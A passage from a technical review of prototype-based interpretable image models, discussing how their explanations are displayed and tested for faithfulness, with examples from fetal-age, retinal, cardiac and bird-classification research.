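The label in INSightR-Net's figure is the number that the model uses in its average. Hesse and Namburete assigned this number before training, so it may not match the doctors' grade for the eye in the picture, and a label of −0.9 cannot match any grade.

When the prototypes are patches, it can make sense to show a label that differs from the grade of the eye the patch came from. The same small lesion can occur in eyes of different grades, and the label then gives how much a match with that lesion counts towards the prediction, not how diseased the original eye was. But most readers would assume that a number printed beside a photograph describes the photograph.

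Printing the doctors' grade instead of the assigned label would make the caption accurate, but readers could no longer calculate the model's prediction from the displayed numbers. Suppose two prototypes with equal weights have assigned labels of 3.2 and 2.0, and both come from eyes graded 2. The model predicts 2.6, but the displayed grades average 2.0. A display could avoid this problem by printing both numbers, for example "eye graded 2, counts as 3.2".

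Hesse and colleagues also kept the assigned labels fixed in ExPeRT. The metric loss should keep the labels close to the true ages, but any gap could be more misleading because the reader sees a whole brain and will assume that the label is that person's age. The adult model has 100 prototypes and only about 450 training scans in each run. The projection step, as Hesse and colleagues describe it, doesn't prevent two prototypes from being projected onto the same scan. If that happened, one person could appear twice in an explanation at two different ages.

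ProtoEFNet avoids this mismatch because projection updates the label along with the prototype. This makes the display easier to trust but changes the predictions slightly. If the label of a prototype with 40 per cent of the weight changes from 50 to 54, the prediction rises by 1.6 percentage points. The 5-point limit that Ghamary and colleagues set for projection keeps such changes small. The new label still includes the error in the original measurement, which can be considerable for ejection fraction.

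The binned fetal-age model has no prototype labels. Nicolson and colleagues compare its explanation to a clinician judging a fetus to be 30 weeks old because it looks like a 30-week fetus they have seen before. This comparison is easy to understand but simpler than the calculation, in which the same patch may count towards 28, 30 and 32 weeks.

The model also reports its estimate as a range, such as 18–20 weeks. A range avoids the false precision of a figure like 148 days, which is ExPeRT's prediction in one published example. Readers may mistake the range for an error bar, but its width depends only on how Nicolson and colleagues divided pregnancy into bins. The average error on the 65 scans in their study was 9.4 days, while most bins extend only 7 days either side of the middle. If the errors are measured from the middle, the true age must have been outside the displayed range for some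 scans. A single prediction with a calibrated error bar would be more informative than either format.

### Crops, boxes and overlays

A whole-image prototype needs no marking, but the display of a patch prototype has to show which part of the training image the patch came from. A crop does this most directly, but it removes the surroundings, and without them a reader may be unable to tell where in the brain a small square of grey tissue from a scan belongs. A box keeps the surroundings but doesn't show which pixels inside it match best. A heatmap shows how the similarity varies, but its colours can obscure the tissue the reader needs to examine.

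Boxes depend heavily on a threshold. ProtoPNet's boxes enclose the top 5 per cent of pixels in the enlarged similarity map, but *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes the same method with the top 10 per cent, which doubles the number of pixels a box must enclose. Boxes also depend on the shape of the map. If a prototype matches two small spots in opposite corners, the smallest box containing both covers nearly the whole image, including a large area that doesn't match.

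Xu-Darme and colleagues propose another way to draw the part. Their program finds the grid cell with the highest similarity score, then works backwards through the network to estimate how much each pixel affected that score. It keeps the most important 2 per cent of pixels, about 1,000 on a standard image, and crops the picture around them. The geospatial classifier instead shows the patch's receptive field, which contains every pixel that could have affected the score. In a deep network, this area can be too large to show which pixels mattered.

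The choice between boxes and similarity maps can also affect how well a model scores in a test of its explanations. FunnyBirds, a benchmark for explanation methods, used maps of pixel importance for every method except ProtoPNet, for which it used boxes. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) scored ProtoPNet using both boxes and similarity maps. The scores differed, and the paper recommends the maps because they are closer to how ProtoPNet works. This result is for classification, but a regression model that draws boxes from similarity maps would face the same problem, since a low score might reflect the box rather than the model.

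A designer also has to choose between showing one heatmap and two. A map on the new image alone can show that something near a brain ventricle matched, but not whether it matched a ventricle or a piece of skull in the example. A second map, on the example, shows which part it matched. Two maps are even more useful for video. Ghamary and colleagues show a new clip beside its top prototype, with both maps bright on the wall of the left ventricle while the heart contracts. If one map had been bright during contraction and the other during filling, a cardiologist could have seen that the model was comparing different phases of the heartbeat.

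### Colours, scores and weights

A program can set the colour scale separately for each heatmap or use one scale for all of them. With separate scales, the best match in each map is always bright red, even when it is poor. A shared scale makes the maps comparable, but it is hard to use with INSightR-Net's similarity function, which gives similarities of about 12,800 and 128 for squared distances of 0.01 and 1. On a shared scale proportional to similarity, the second map would reach only 1 per cent of the first one's brightness and would look blank. ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula gives 4.6 and 0.7 for the same distances, so both maps would be visible. A designer could colour INSightR-Net's maps by the logarithm of the similarity without changing the model, but would then have to explain that brightness is not proportional to a patch's effect on the prediction.

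INSightR-Net's figure prints a similarity score beside each example. A reader can use the scores to compare the matches, but can't compute a weighted sum of the labels without knowing how much importance the model gives each prototype. Printing the weights instead would let the reader compute the sum, but would hide how good the matches are. In a model that always divides by the total weight, three poor matches can have the same weights as three excellent ones. A figure can show both numbers. ProtoEFNet produces a score sheet of each prototype's contribution, and Ghamary and colleagues discuss the similarity scores alongside it.

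An example with almost no weight can still be useful. For the clip with an ejection fraction of 13 per cent, the explanation shows a prototype marked 11, with a thin wall that hardly moves, and a contrasting one marked 60, in which the wall and valve move normally. The second example adds nothing to completeness, but it helps a reader who has never seen a failing heart, because the weak movement is much easier to recognise next to normal movement.

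In ExPeRT, Hesse and colleagues show the new scan next to its four closest prototypes, each with a coloured border that represents its label, and include no heatmap. If the distances matched the age differences perfectly, the four fetal examples could have 97 per cent of the weight, so this display can be nearly complete. The colours are less practical because the scale in the fetal example covers about 15 days, and few people could read an age to the nearest day from a shade. Printed numbers would be easier to use and let a reader redo the sum.

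Beside the scans, a graph shows each prototype as a coloured dot on the bell curve that converts distance into weight, so a reader can see at once whether the closest example is a near match or lies at the edge of the permitted radius. After making the prediction, the program places prototypes labelled below the predicted age at negative distances on the graph. Hesse and colleagues explain that they did this only for the plot and that the model's distances have no sign. Without that note, a reader would reasonably conclude that the network had judged the new brain to be older than some examples and younger than others.

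ExPeRT's rearranged squares also show a simplified version of the calculation, because each position shows only the best match. If one square has 60 per cent of the match and another has 40 per cent, only the first is shown. The same square can appear in two places while another is missing. When a square moves to the other side of the brain, the program mirrors it. This makes matching anatomy easier to recognise, but it also makes the rearranged brain look more natural than it would with the unmirrored squares.

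In the published figure, red borders mark squares that the model matched wrongly. Hesse and colleagues could draw them because they knew which hemisphere was visible in each image. They also added the orange line along the Sylvian fissure, a deep groove in the side of the brain. A clinician looking at a new scan would have neither aid unless another program or person had already identified the anatomy.

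### Letting readers change the display

A designer could leave some of these choices to the reader. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) is an exploratory study of this idea. It used a bird classification task and 24 participants with varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. The explanations were mock-ups, which let the team closely control what each participant saw.

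Each participant tried 12 mock-ups during a video call of 90 to 100 minutes. There were three types of explanation: heatmaps, bar charts of named concepts such as "wings", and prototypes. Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones:

- A slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- An overlay linked image and words when the participant moved the cursor over the explanation. For heatmaps and prototypes, it named the nearest part of the bird.
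- An editor let the participant change the bird through six menus, each with two options, such as a red or a blue wing. The explanation and the predicted species could change in response.

Participants had about two minutes to explore each mock-up before answering questions, including which parts of the bird were most and least important according to the explanation.

Participants liked the overlays most, preferring them to both the static version and the editor, and found it easiest to connect areas of the image with named parts when using them. Twelve participants said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming, and one liked the prototype version because it ranked the similarity scores automatically.

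The editor had six menus that could produce 64 different birds, and 12 participants found it overwhelming. One complained that too much was happening when prototypes appeared while they were editing the photograph. But 20 of the 24 found the editor useful for understanding the model's general reasoning, and six used it to work out what a confusing bar chart meant. In 61 of the 72 trials with the editor, participants changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions.

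Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time, limiting the number of possible results and starting with a static view that is useful by itself. The evidence for these recommendations is modest. All the participants had academic or research affiliations, and the versions differed in more than their controls. For example, the heatmap with a slider also replaced the colour gradient with a simple mask. Since the explanations were mock-ups, the study couldn't test whether interaction helped people understand a real network more accurately.

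The slider would be the easiest of the three to adapt to a weighted mean. A display could open with three or four examples, let the reader add more, and update the completeness each time. Readers could also remove an example and see the prediction change, since recalculating it takes only arithmetic. Overlays would need a program to locate anatomical structures or an expert to label them. An editor would be much harder to build for medical scans, because it would have to produce realistic images of, say, the same brain with larger ventricles. Nicolson and colleagues note that the generative models used for such edits offer little guarantee of plausible and clinically meaningful results.

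More control could also make misplaced trust worse. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

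## Tests of where the heatmaps point

Suppose a model estimates the age of a fetus from a scan, and the similarity heatmap for one example is bright over the cerebellum. The heatmap supports the claim that the scan most resembles the example there, but only if each cell of the network's grid describes the pixels beneath it. It does not support the claim that the cerebellum's pixels caused the resemblance, or that they changed the predicted age. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false.

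### Matching an example without moving the prediction

In INSightR-Net, each prototype's weight is proportional to its similarity to the image. If a small change to some pixels alters the similarities, the prediction changes by approximately

Σⱼ pullⱼ × fractional change in similarity to prototype j

where the pull is again weight × (label − prediction). In the opening example, the pulls of the 28-, 30- and 33-week prototypes are −0.50, −0.25 and +0.75 weeks. Suppose a clear view of the skull makes all three similarities 10 per cent higher. The effects are −0.05, −0.025 and +0.075 weeks, which add up to zero. The skull could be bright on all three heatmaps without affecting the predicted age.

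If a ventricle instead raised only the similarity to the 33-week example by 10 per cent, the prediction would rise by about 0.07 weeks, or half a day. Although the ventricle would be bright on only one heatmap, it would change the prediction more than the skull would.

### Coarse cells and wide receptive fields

A similarity heatmap cannot locate a match more precisely than one grid cell. On a retinal photograph 512 pixels wide, each cell of a 9 by 9 grid is about 57 pixels wide. A bulge in a blood vessel may be only a few pixels wide, so even a perfectly reliable heatmap could show only the region that contains it.

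A more serious problem is that a cell's features can depend on pixels far outside the cell. The area that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, grows with every layer because each filter combines neighbouring cells from the layer before. Near the end of a ResNet-18, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so each of the last three 3 by 3 filters widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. After all the layers, the receptive field is a square 435 pixels wide, almost twice the width of ProtoPNet's bird photographs and 2.7 times that of ExPeRT's fetal images.

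In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) likewise note that each cell's receptive field is the whole image in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, the network families usually used in ProtoPNet. They also built a small counterexample to the idea that a bright cell must lie over the pixels that made it bright. The input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top left pixel is on. Two convolutional layers, each with a filter that copies the value from its own top left corner, move this signal down and to the right, so only the bottom right cell of the 2 by 2 output is active. Enlarging this output gives a heatmap that is bright at the bottom right, although the only pixel that was on is at the top left.

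The example proves that a cell's position alone isn't enough to locate its cause. Trained networks may not behave this way, and pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the heatmaps mislead in practice.

### Altering the image outside the box

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* describes a direct test on bird classifiers. For each test photograph, the program finds the prototype with the highest similarity score and draws a box around the brightest tenth of its heatmap. It then alters only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using the gradient at each step to find the change that lowers the score most.

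If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, the score would not fall. The benchmark measures how much of the score is lost and how far the box moves, calculated as the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. It also measures the loss of accuracy and how many more prototypes of other species now outscore the original one.

The table compares ProtoPNet with TesNet, a related classifier that measures similarity by projecting latent patches onto prototypes instead of using distances. Both use a ResNet-34 network, and the retrained versions include the remedy described below.

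| Model | Accuracy before the changes | Score lost | Box moved | Extra prototypes ranked above | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 8.2 points |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 76.5% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 1.6 | 2.5 points |
| TesNet | 81.6% | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 5.8 points |
| TesNet, retrained | 82.6% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.4 | 1.9 points |

The drop in the top score is the clearest evidence, because ProtoPNet's score fell by almost a quarter although nothing inside the box had changed. The ranking and accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the altered area may contain parts of the bird that other prototypes match correctly. This could explain why TesNet lost 5.8 points of accuracy when its top score barely changed.

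These results also come from deliberately harmful changes, so they show that distant pixels can affect a match but not how much they do in ordinary photographs.

The remedy has two parts. The first is an extra loss term that penalises differences between two similarity maps for each training image, one from the full image and one with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out. Running each image through the network twice makes training about 40 per cent slower. The second part is to cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, which adds almost no training time.

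Most of the improvement came from covering rectangles, the part of the remedy that takes little computation. On its own, this part cut ProtoPNet's lost score from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised the model's accuracy to 78.6 per cent. TesNet's best version used only this part. The remedy helped much less with ProtoPool. ProtoPool's lost score fell from 11.2 to 8.4 per cent, and its box moved almost as far as before.

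### Tracing a similarity score back to pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a method for finding the pixels that caused a match. PRP divides the similarity score among the parts of the network that produced it, working backwards one layer at a time to the pixels.

The score comes from the best-matching cell, so PRP assigns all of it to that cell. It then divides the score among the numbers in the cell's latent patch, in inverse proportion to the squared difference between each number and its counterpart in the prototype. If a patch had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, they would get 80 and 20 per cent of the score. In the convolutional layers, PRP then passes each unit's share back to its inputs according to how much each input added to the unit's output, ignoring negative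 contributions.

A PRP heatmap has much finer detail than an enlarged grid, and it can mark separate areas that contributed to the same match. But it depends on the rules for dividing the score. For example, a number that is zero in both the patch and the prototype counts as perfect agreement, so PRP gives it a large share of the score even though it may stand for a feature that neither picture contains.

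Gautam and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs after adding a false clue, a yellow square like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. The trained ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs that had the square but only 6.5 per cent of those without it, so it was relying on the square.

ProtoPNet's own heatmaps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had learned part of the square. Removing those two seemed to fix the problem, as accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6 per cent. But when the team retrained only the last layer, accuracy on these signs rose back to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. The other eight prototypes must also have contained information about the square, although little of this was visible in their heatmaps.

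A second model was trained with the square on half of the stop signs. For one test image, the PRP maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, some strongly and some weakly. ProtoPNet's heatmaps for the same image were bright over wide areas near the square. Removing the two prototypes that seemed, from those heatmaps, to respond to the square did not change accuracy for signs with the square.

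PRP explains one similarity score, so it doesn't show which pixels affected the final prediction. Wolf and colleagues point out that if a classifier's last layer is linear, a program can add up the pixel maps of all the prototypes, using that layer's weights. A regression model that divides by the total weight isn't linear in this sense, but for small changes a program could divide each map by its similarity score, multiply it by the prototype's pull and add up the results. The combined map, measured in weeks, would show which pixels push the predicted age up and which push it down.

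### Deleting the brightest pixels

If a pixel map correctly identifies the cause of a match, deleting the pixels it marks as most important should destroy the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 2 per cent of each image in small steps and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original cell. They compared enlarged heatmaps with PRP and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. They tested both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a classifier that uses prototype matches to choose a path through a decision tree.

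The table shows the share of the score that remained, averaged over all deletion steps. Lower figures are better. All three models use a ResNet-50.

| Model and images | Enlarged heatmap | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototypes from cropped bird photographs | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet, matching areas in test photographs of cars | 88% | 70% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, prototypes from uncropped bird photographs | 98% | 90% | 76% |

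Deleting the image pixels that ProtoTree's heatmaps marked as brightest barely weakened the match, so those pixels could hardly have caused it. The methods differed much less on the cropped photographs, where the bird fills most of the picture and any method's heatmap is likely to fall on it.

Bad heatmaps hid a real fault in the traffic-sign experiment, but they can also make a model look more biased than it is. The enlarged heatmaps showed 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background instead of a bird, while PRP showed only 0.5 per cent there, which is a single prototype.

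Wolf and colleagues ran a similar test with Shapley values, which they approximated for every pixel. They deleted the most important pixels from each prototype's own training image and recorded how far the image moved away from the prototype in feature space. Their summary score for birds was about 3.7 with the Shapley maps and 0.0004 with the enlarged heatmaps. The Shapley maps also scored more than a thousand times higher than the heatmaps on dog photographs and chest X-rays.

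This gap is far bigger than the one Xu-Darme and colleagues found on cropped birds, probably in part because of the choice of measure. ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity halves when the squared distance rises from zero to 0.01, so damage that barely changes the distance can greatly reduce the similarity. The methods that trace the match through the network did better in both tests, but the factor of a thousand is weak evidence of how misleading a heatmap would be to a person.

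The Shapley maps were better but no easier to read. Many covered most of the bird and large areas of background, which Wolf and colleagues take as evidence that a prototype encodes most of the image. If they are right, a small crop can't represent what the network compares.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Schlinge and colleagues used PRP to draw the prototypes in their 2025 comparison of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. To test the drawings on bird photographs, they put a box around the top 5 per cent of pixels in each PRP map, added random noise outside it and measured what changed inside the model. Random noise is a gentler test than the deliberately harmful changes in the misalignment benchmark, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

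PRP worked best on PIP-Net, whose features separate the parts of an object more clearly. In ProtoPNet, the position of the best match shifted more, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that its prototypes depend on a broader area of the image than PRP captures. ProtoPool's heatmaps were even less reliable. PRP improves on enlarged heatmaps, but a tidy PRP map can still leave out pixels that matter.

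The problem is harder in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other through self-attention. After a few layers, the features at a bird's head can contain information from its wings or the branch below. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much several prototype and part-based classifiers depend on this exchange.

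They ran each explained region through the network without the rest of the image. On birds, accuracy fell by 40 to 48 points for transformer versions of ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer, and by 82 points, to nearly chance level, for ProtoViT. Some of this loss could come from the networks never having seen isolated regions in training. But retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so the models did rely on information outside the regions their explanations showed.

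In another test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the image's average colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. In existing models, 75 to 95 per cent remained, so a model could still attribute strong evidence to a bird's head that was no longer visible.

Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, encodes each part separately and passes information only between named pairs of parts. Its score for a species is an exact sum of contributions from parts and pairs. When a part was painted over, the model kept only 3 per cent of that part's evidence. Its ranking of parts also matched the effect of removing them far better than the other models' rankings did, with a correlation of 0.94 against 0.34 at most. Its average accuracy over 11 sets of images was higher than that of the interpretable models it replaced, so at least in classification, explanations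 can be confined to the right pixels without losing accuracy.

### The heatmaps of regression models

All these experiments used classifiers, but some of the findings depend on parts that the regression models share. Like ProtoPNet, INSightR-Net and the binned fetal-age model compare prototypes with the cells of a convolutional network's feature map and enlarge the resulting grid. Their heatmaps therefore have the same limited resolution, and the bright pixels are not guaranteed to have caused the match. How often these heatmaps mislead is unknown, because the size of the error in the classifier experiments varied so much between models, networks and types of image.

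INSightR-Net's similarity function could make the problem worse. Suppose that changing only pixels outside the highlighted area increases a squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2. The similarity would fall by 25 per cent with ProtoPNet's function and by 50 per cent with INSightR-Net's. If the 33-week prototype in the opening example lost half its similarity, the prediction would drop from 30.5 to 30.1 weeks, or by about three days.

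The ProtoTree result also casts some doubt on an earlier criticism of INSightR-Net. Hesse and colleagues found that many of its fetal prototypes fell on background or skull. To the extent that they relied on enlarged heatmaps, the display may partly explain this finding. Running PRP or a deletion test on the same model would help to check this, although PRP would need a new first step to suit INSightR-Net's similarity function.

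ExPeRT has no similarity heatmaps, and Xu-Darme and colleagues left whole-image prototypes out of their study because a single list of numbers for a whole image can't be traced to particular places in it. But ExPeRT keeps a grid of patches, and its display of rearranged squares assumes that each patch describes the square beneath it. With a receptive field wider than the image, a patch on the left side of the brain can contain information from the right. The display could therefore show a sensible match between two squares when the network had partly compared other areas of the images.

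Covering parts of images during training might transfer to regression less easily than the problem it is meant to fix. It encourages a network to recognise local features, which suits bird heads and probably small lesions in the retina. But age may depend on proportions across the whole brain, so a model that could use only local evidence might predict it less accurately. IsoPartFormer's separate contributions from pairs of parts could preserve some of these relationships, but it would need a new last layer to predict a number.

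ProtoEFNet's heatmaps come from the occurrence maps it uses to blend patches. Gautam and colleagues warn that XProtoNet, a chest X-ray classifier with similar maps, has the same problem as ProtoPNet because it also enlarges a coarse grid without tracing the signal back through the network. Ghamary and colleagues judged ProtoEFNet's maps by eye, comparing them with a Grad-CAM map from CoReEcho. But the Grad-CAM map comes from a different model and estimates which areas affect that model's output, not how patches are blended.

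A heatmap that agrees with anatomy is plausible, meaning that it looks right to an expert. A faithful heatmap shows what the model used, even if that looks wrong. Gautam and colleagues used a collection of horse photographs, about a fifth of which carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the PRP map marked the text of the watermark. Anyone scoring maps by how well they covered the horse would have rejected this one, although it exposed a real fault in the model.

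For ProtoEFNet, the ventricle outlines that come with the videos would allow a test of faithfulness. One could blur everything outside the outline, then everything inside it, and compare how much the predicted ejection fraction changes.

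## Tests of what the model means by similar

A heatmap can mark the right pixels without showing what they have in common with the prototype. Suppose a fetal scan matches a 30-week prototype at the edge of a ventricle. The match could come from a similar ventricle shape or width, from equally grainy tissue, or from a shadow beside both ventricles, and the heatmap and similarity score could look the same in each case. A clinician would probably assume that the ventricles have a similar shape or width.

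Two patches with similar features may not look alike to a person, because training moves their features closer together whenever treating them alike reduces the error. The network also discards most of the picture. The smallest version of ProtoPNet reduces 150,528 pixel values to 6,272 numbers, so many different pictures must have nearly the same features. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* cites research suggesting that people judge similarity largely by shape, while networks trained on everyday photographs often rely on texture.

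Apart from one finding about INSightR-Net, the experiments below all used classifiers.

### Moving a match with noise

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. Their two experiments on bird photographs show that the network can give a high score to patches that look different to a person and a low score to patches that look similar.

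The first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. A program then altered the relevant areas in 40 small steps, using the gradient to raise the similarity at the bird's stomach and lower it at the head. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. Afterwards, the head prototype matched the stomach better than the head. The predicted species was still correct, so checking the prediction would not have revealed the problem.

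Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the five best matches in each of 200 photographs. They counted a success if they could move at least one, and they succeeded on nearly every photograph. They also tried a remedy, adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images so that the network learns to resist it.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Photographs with a movable match |
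|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training reduced the problem by about two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, which would rule it out for most uses. Medical scans rarely contain noise designed to mislead a network, so the second experiment is more relevant to them.

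### Matching by compression marks

For the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the 200 bird species and heavily compressed their training photographs as JPEGs, which leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident if a team collected its images from several sources.

They then compared compressed and original versions of the same test photographs. In their examples, the prototype that best matched the compressed version had a much lower similarity score on the original, and other prototypes often ranked above it. With a ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2 per cent on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training images, but 44.8 per cent on the originals. The two test sets differ only in the photographs of half the species, which are compressed in the first set. If the model was equally accurate on both halves of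 the first set, its accuracy on the original photographs of the compressed species was about 9 per cent.

The explanations did not reveal this. They showed a bird beside a similar bird, with matching areas highlighted on both. Compression artifacts cover the whole image, so even a heatmap that located the match perfectly could not have singled them out.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that scanner noise in MRI and speckle (the grain in ultrasound images) could cause the same problem, although they tested neither. The adult MRI scans used for ExPeRT came from three London sites with different scanners. If one site had scanned mostly older people, the network could have learned to match scans partly by their noise, and a reader comparing the matched scans would see only two similar brains.

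This problem was easier to fix. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the model after giving every training image a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, whatever species it showed. The ResNet-18 version then had an accuracy of 74.7 per cent on the partly compressed test set and 76.3 per cent on the originals, close to the 75.8 per cent of an ordinary ProtoPNet. Compression still affected the similarity scores, but much less than before. The team could do this only because it knew which clue to remove.

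### Finding out why two patches match

Another response is to measure which visual properties a match depends on and print them beside the example. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta and colleagues did this for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 bird prototypes. They made five altered versions of each photograph:

- For contrast, they blended the photograph with a uniform grey.
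- For saturation, they blended it with a black-and-white copy.
- For hue, they shifted all the colours, turning a blue bird purple, for example.
- For shape, they bent the picture along a wave.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a noise filter.

The importance of a property is the drop in similarity at the same place in the image:

importance = original similarity − similarity after the alteration

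If the score falls from 4.0 to 2.5 when the hue changes, hue has an importance of 1.5 for that match. To make the five properties comparable, the team adjusted the alterations until each moved the training images by the same average distance in feature space.

Each prototype also gets an overall importance score for each property, averaged over the training images, with more weight given to images that match the prototype well. Without this weighting, every property would look unimportant, because many images don't contain the prototype's pattern and altering them hardly changes their already low similarity scores.

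Some prototypes meant something different from what their pictures seemed to show. One showed webbed feet, but its scores depended mainly on hue and very little on shape. Its best matches from other species confirmed this, because they had red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it also matched black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

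These checks on individual prototypes are more convincing than the paper's statistical test. Nauta and colleagues compared importance scores from the training and test images and concluded that they did not differ significantly, but they report extremely small p-values. In an ordinary test for a difference, such p-values would indicate a significant difference. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing away texture can slightly change shapes.

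The method can only detect properties that someone thought to alter. Hue would be useless for grey ultrasound images, where a designer might instead vary the speckle, the brightness of the skull or the width of the ventricles. For a regression model, the result could be expressed in the unit of the prediction. If smoothing the speckle changed the estimate from 30.5 to 29.8 weeks, the display could show that speckle had raised the estimate by 0.7 weeks.

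Later work has mostly scored whole models. Schlinge and colleagues measured how much similarity scores change after low-level alterations to an image. *OPAL* (2026) reports whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of a bird across photographs, and whether random noise disrupts the match. Such tests need images with labelled parts, which only one of the paper's five detailed image collections had. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, but it was trained using automatically generated outlines of the parts, so its score partly reflects what it was trained to do.

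*Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares each image with the prototypes shown for it, using two automatic measures that approximate human judgements of similarity. Its model scored 17 per cent better than the best competitor, averaged over five image collections. This is useful evidence that the prototypes look like the image, but it doesn't show that the network matched them on the features a person would notice. Two red birds with webbed feet would look very similar even if the network had matched only their colour.

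### Classifying birds with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested whether a bird classifier needs prototypes that show birds. They used ProtoViT, a vision transformer whose prototypes combine up to four image patches. After training it on 200 bird species, they replaced each prototype with the closest features they could find in photographs of cars, then retrained the last layer. They also did this with photographs of 13 bird species not among the 200.

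| Network | Accuracy with original prototypes | With other bird species | With cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best network, switching to cars lowered performance by only 1.5 percentage points, and cars worked as well as unfamiliar birds. In one explanation, the main reason for identifying a small seabird called the least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

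The result is less surprising given that the network had already learned to separate the species and the team chose the car patches whose features were closest to the old prototypes. The last layer, with a weight for each pairing of the 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, could correct for much of the remaining difference. The method of choosing patches also mattered. When the team ran ProtoViT's usual projection step on the car photographs, accuracy was between 69 and 77 per cent.

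The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the examples are relevant. It does not show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless, because ordinary training takes them from the right kind of image. Anyone would notice a car in an explanation about birds, but a brain scan that matched for the wrong reason would be much harder to spot. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people look for similarities and tend to find them. Even they could suggest plausible links between the birds and cars, such as black wings and black car doors.

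The same substitution might reduce accuracy more in a regression model that averages labels. INSightR-Net has only one adjustable importance per prototype, and ExPeRT computes its weights directly from the distances, so neither could correct for poor substitutes as freely as ProtoViT's last layer can.

Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls the training can make an explanation hide the real cause of a prediction. They trained PIP-Net to reverse its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small mark appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to the original. With one network, the mark changed 91 per cent of the diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. Inspecting all the prototypes beforehand would not reveal the manipulation, because none of the images used to display them contains the mark.

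### Skull and background in fetal scans

INSightR-Net, a regression model that nobody had tampered with, had some doubtful prototypes. Hesse and colleagues trained a version of it on fetal scans, picked some of its prototypes at random and drew a box around the patch that each represented. The boxes marked background and skull rather than the brain structures that change with age, although the model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network.

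The random selection makes this more convincing than a few hand-picked failures, but Hesse and colleagues do not report how many prototypes were affected. A box on the skull also does not prove that the match was meaningless. The box may be in the wrong place, as the tests of heatmaps showed, and the skull may contain information about age because it hardens during pregnancy.

Scaling the images may also have put a clue to the fetus's age in the background. Hesse and colleagues scaled every brain to the average size at 30 weeks so that the network would learn from the brain's structure instead of just its size. Enlarging a smaller, younger brain also enlarges the speckle around it, so coarse speckle could indicate a young fetus. The paper doesn't report testing this. A simple test would be to smooth the speckle outside the brain and see how much the predicted age changes.

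### Removing bad prototypes

When an expert finds a prototype that shows only background, deleting it can reduce the model's accuracy because the remaining weights were fitted with it in place. Retraining can take a long time. Donnelly and colleagues developed Proto-RSet to make such corrections quickly in classifiers.

Proto-RSet keeps the network and prototypes fixed and looks for all the sets of last-layer weights that would work almost as well as the best one. A set of weights w qualifies if

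½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ allowed increase in training loss

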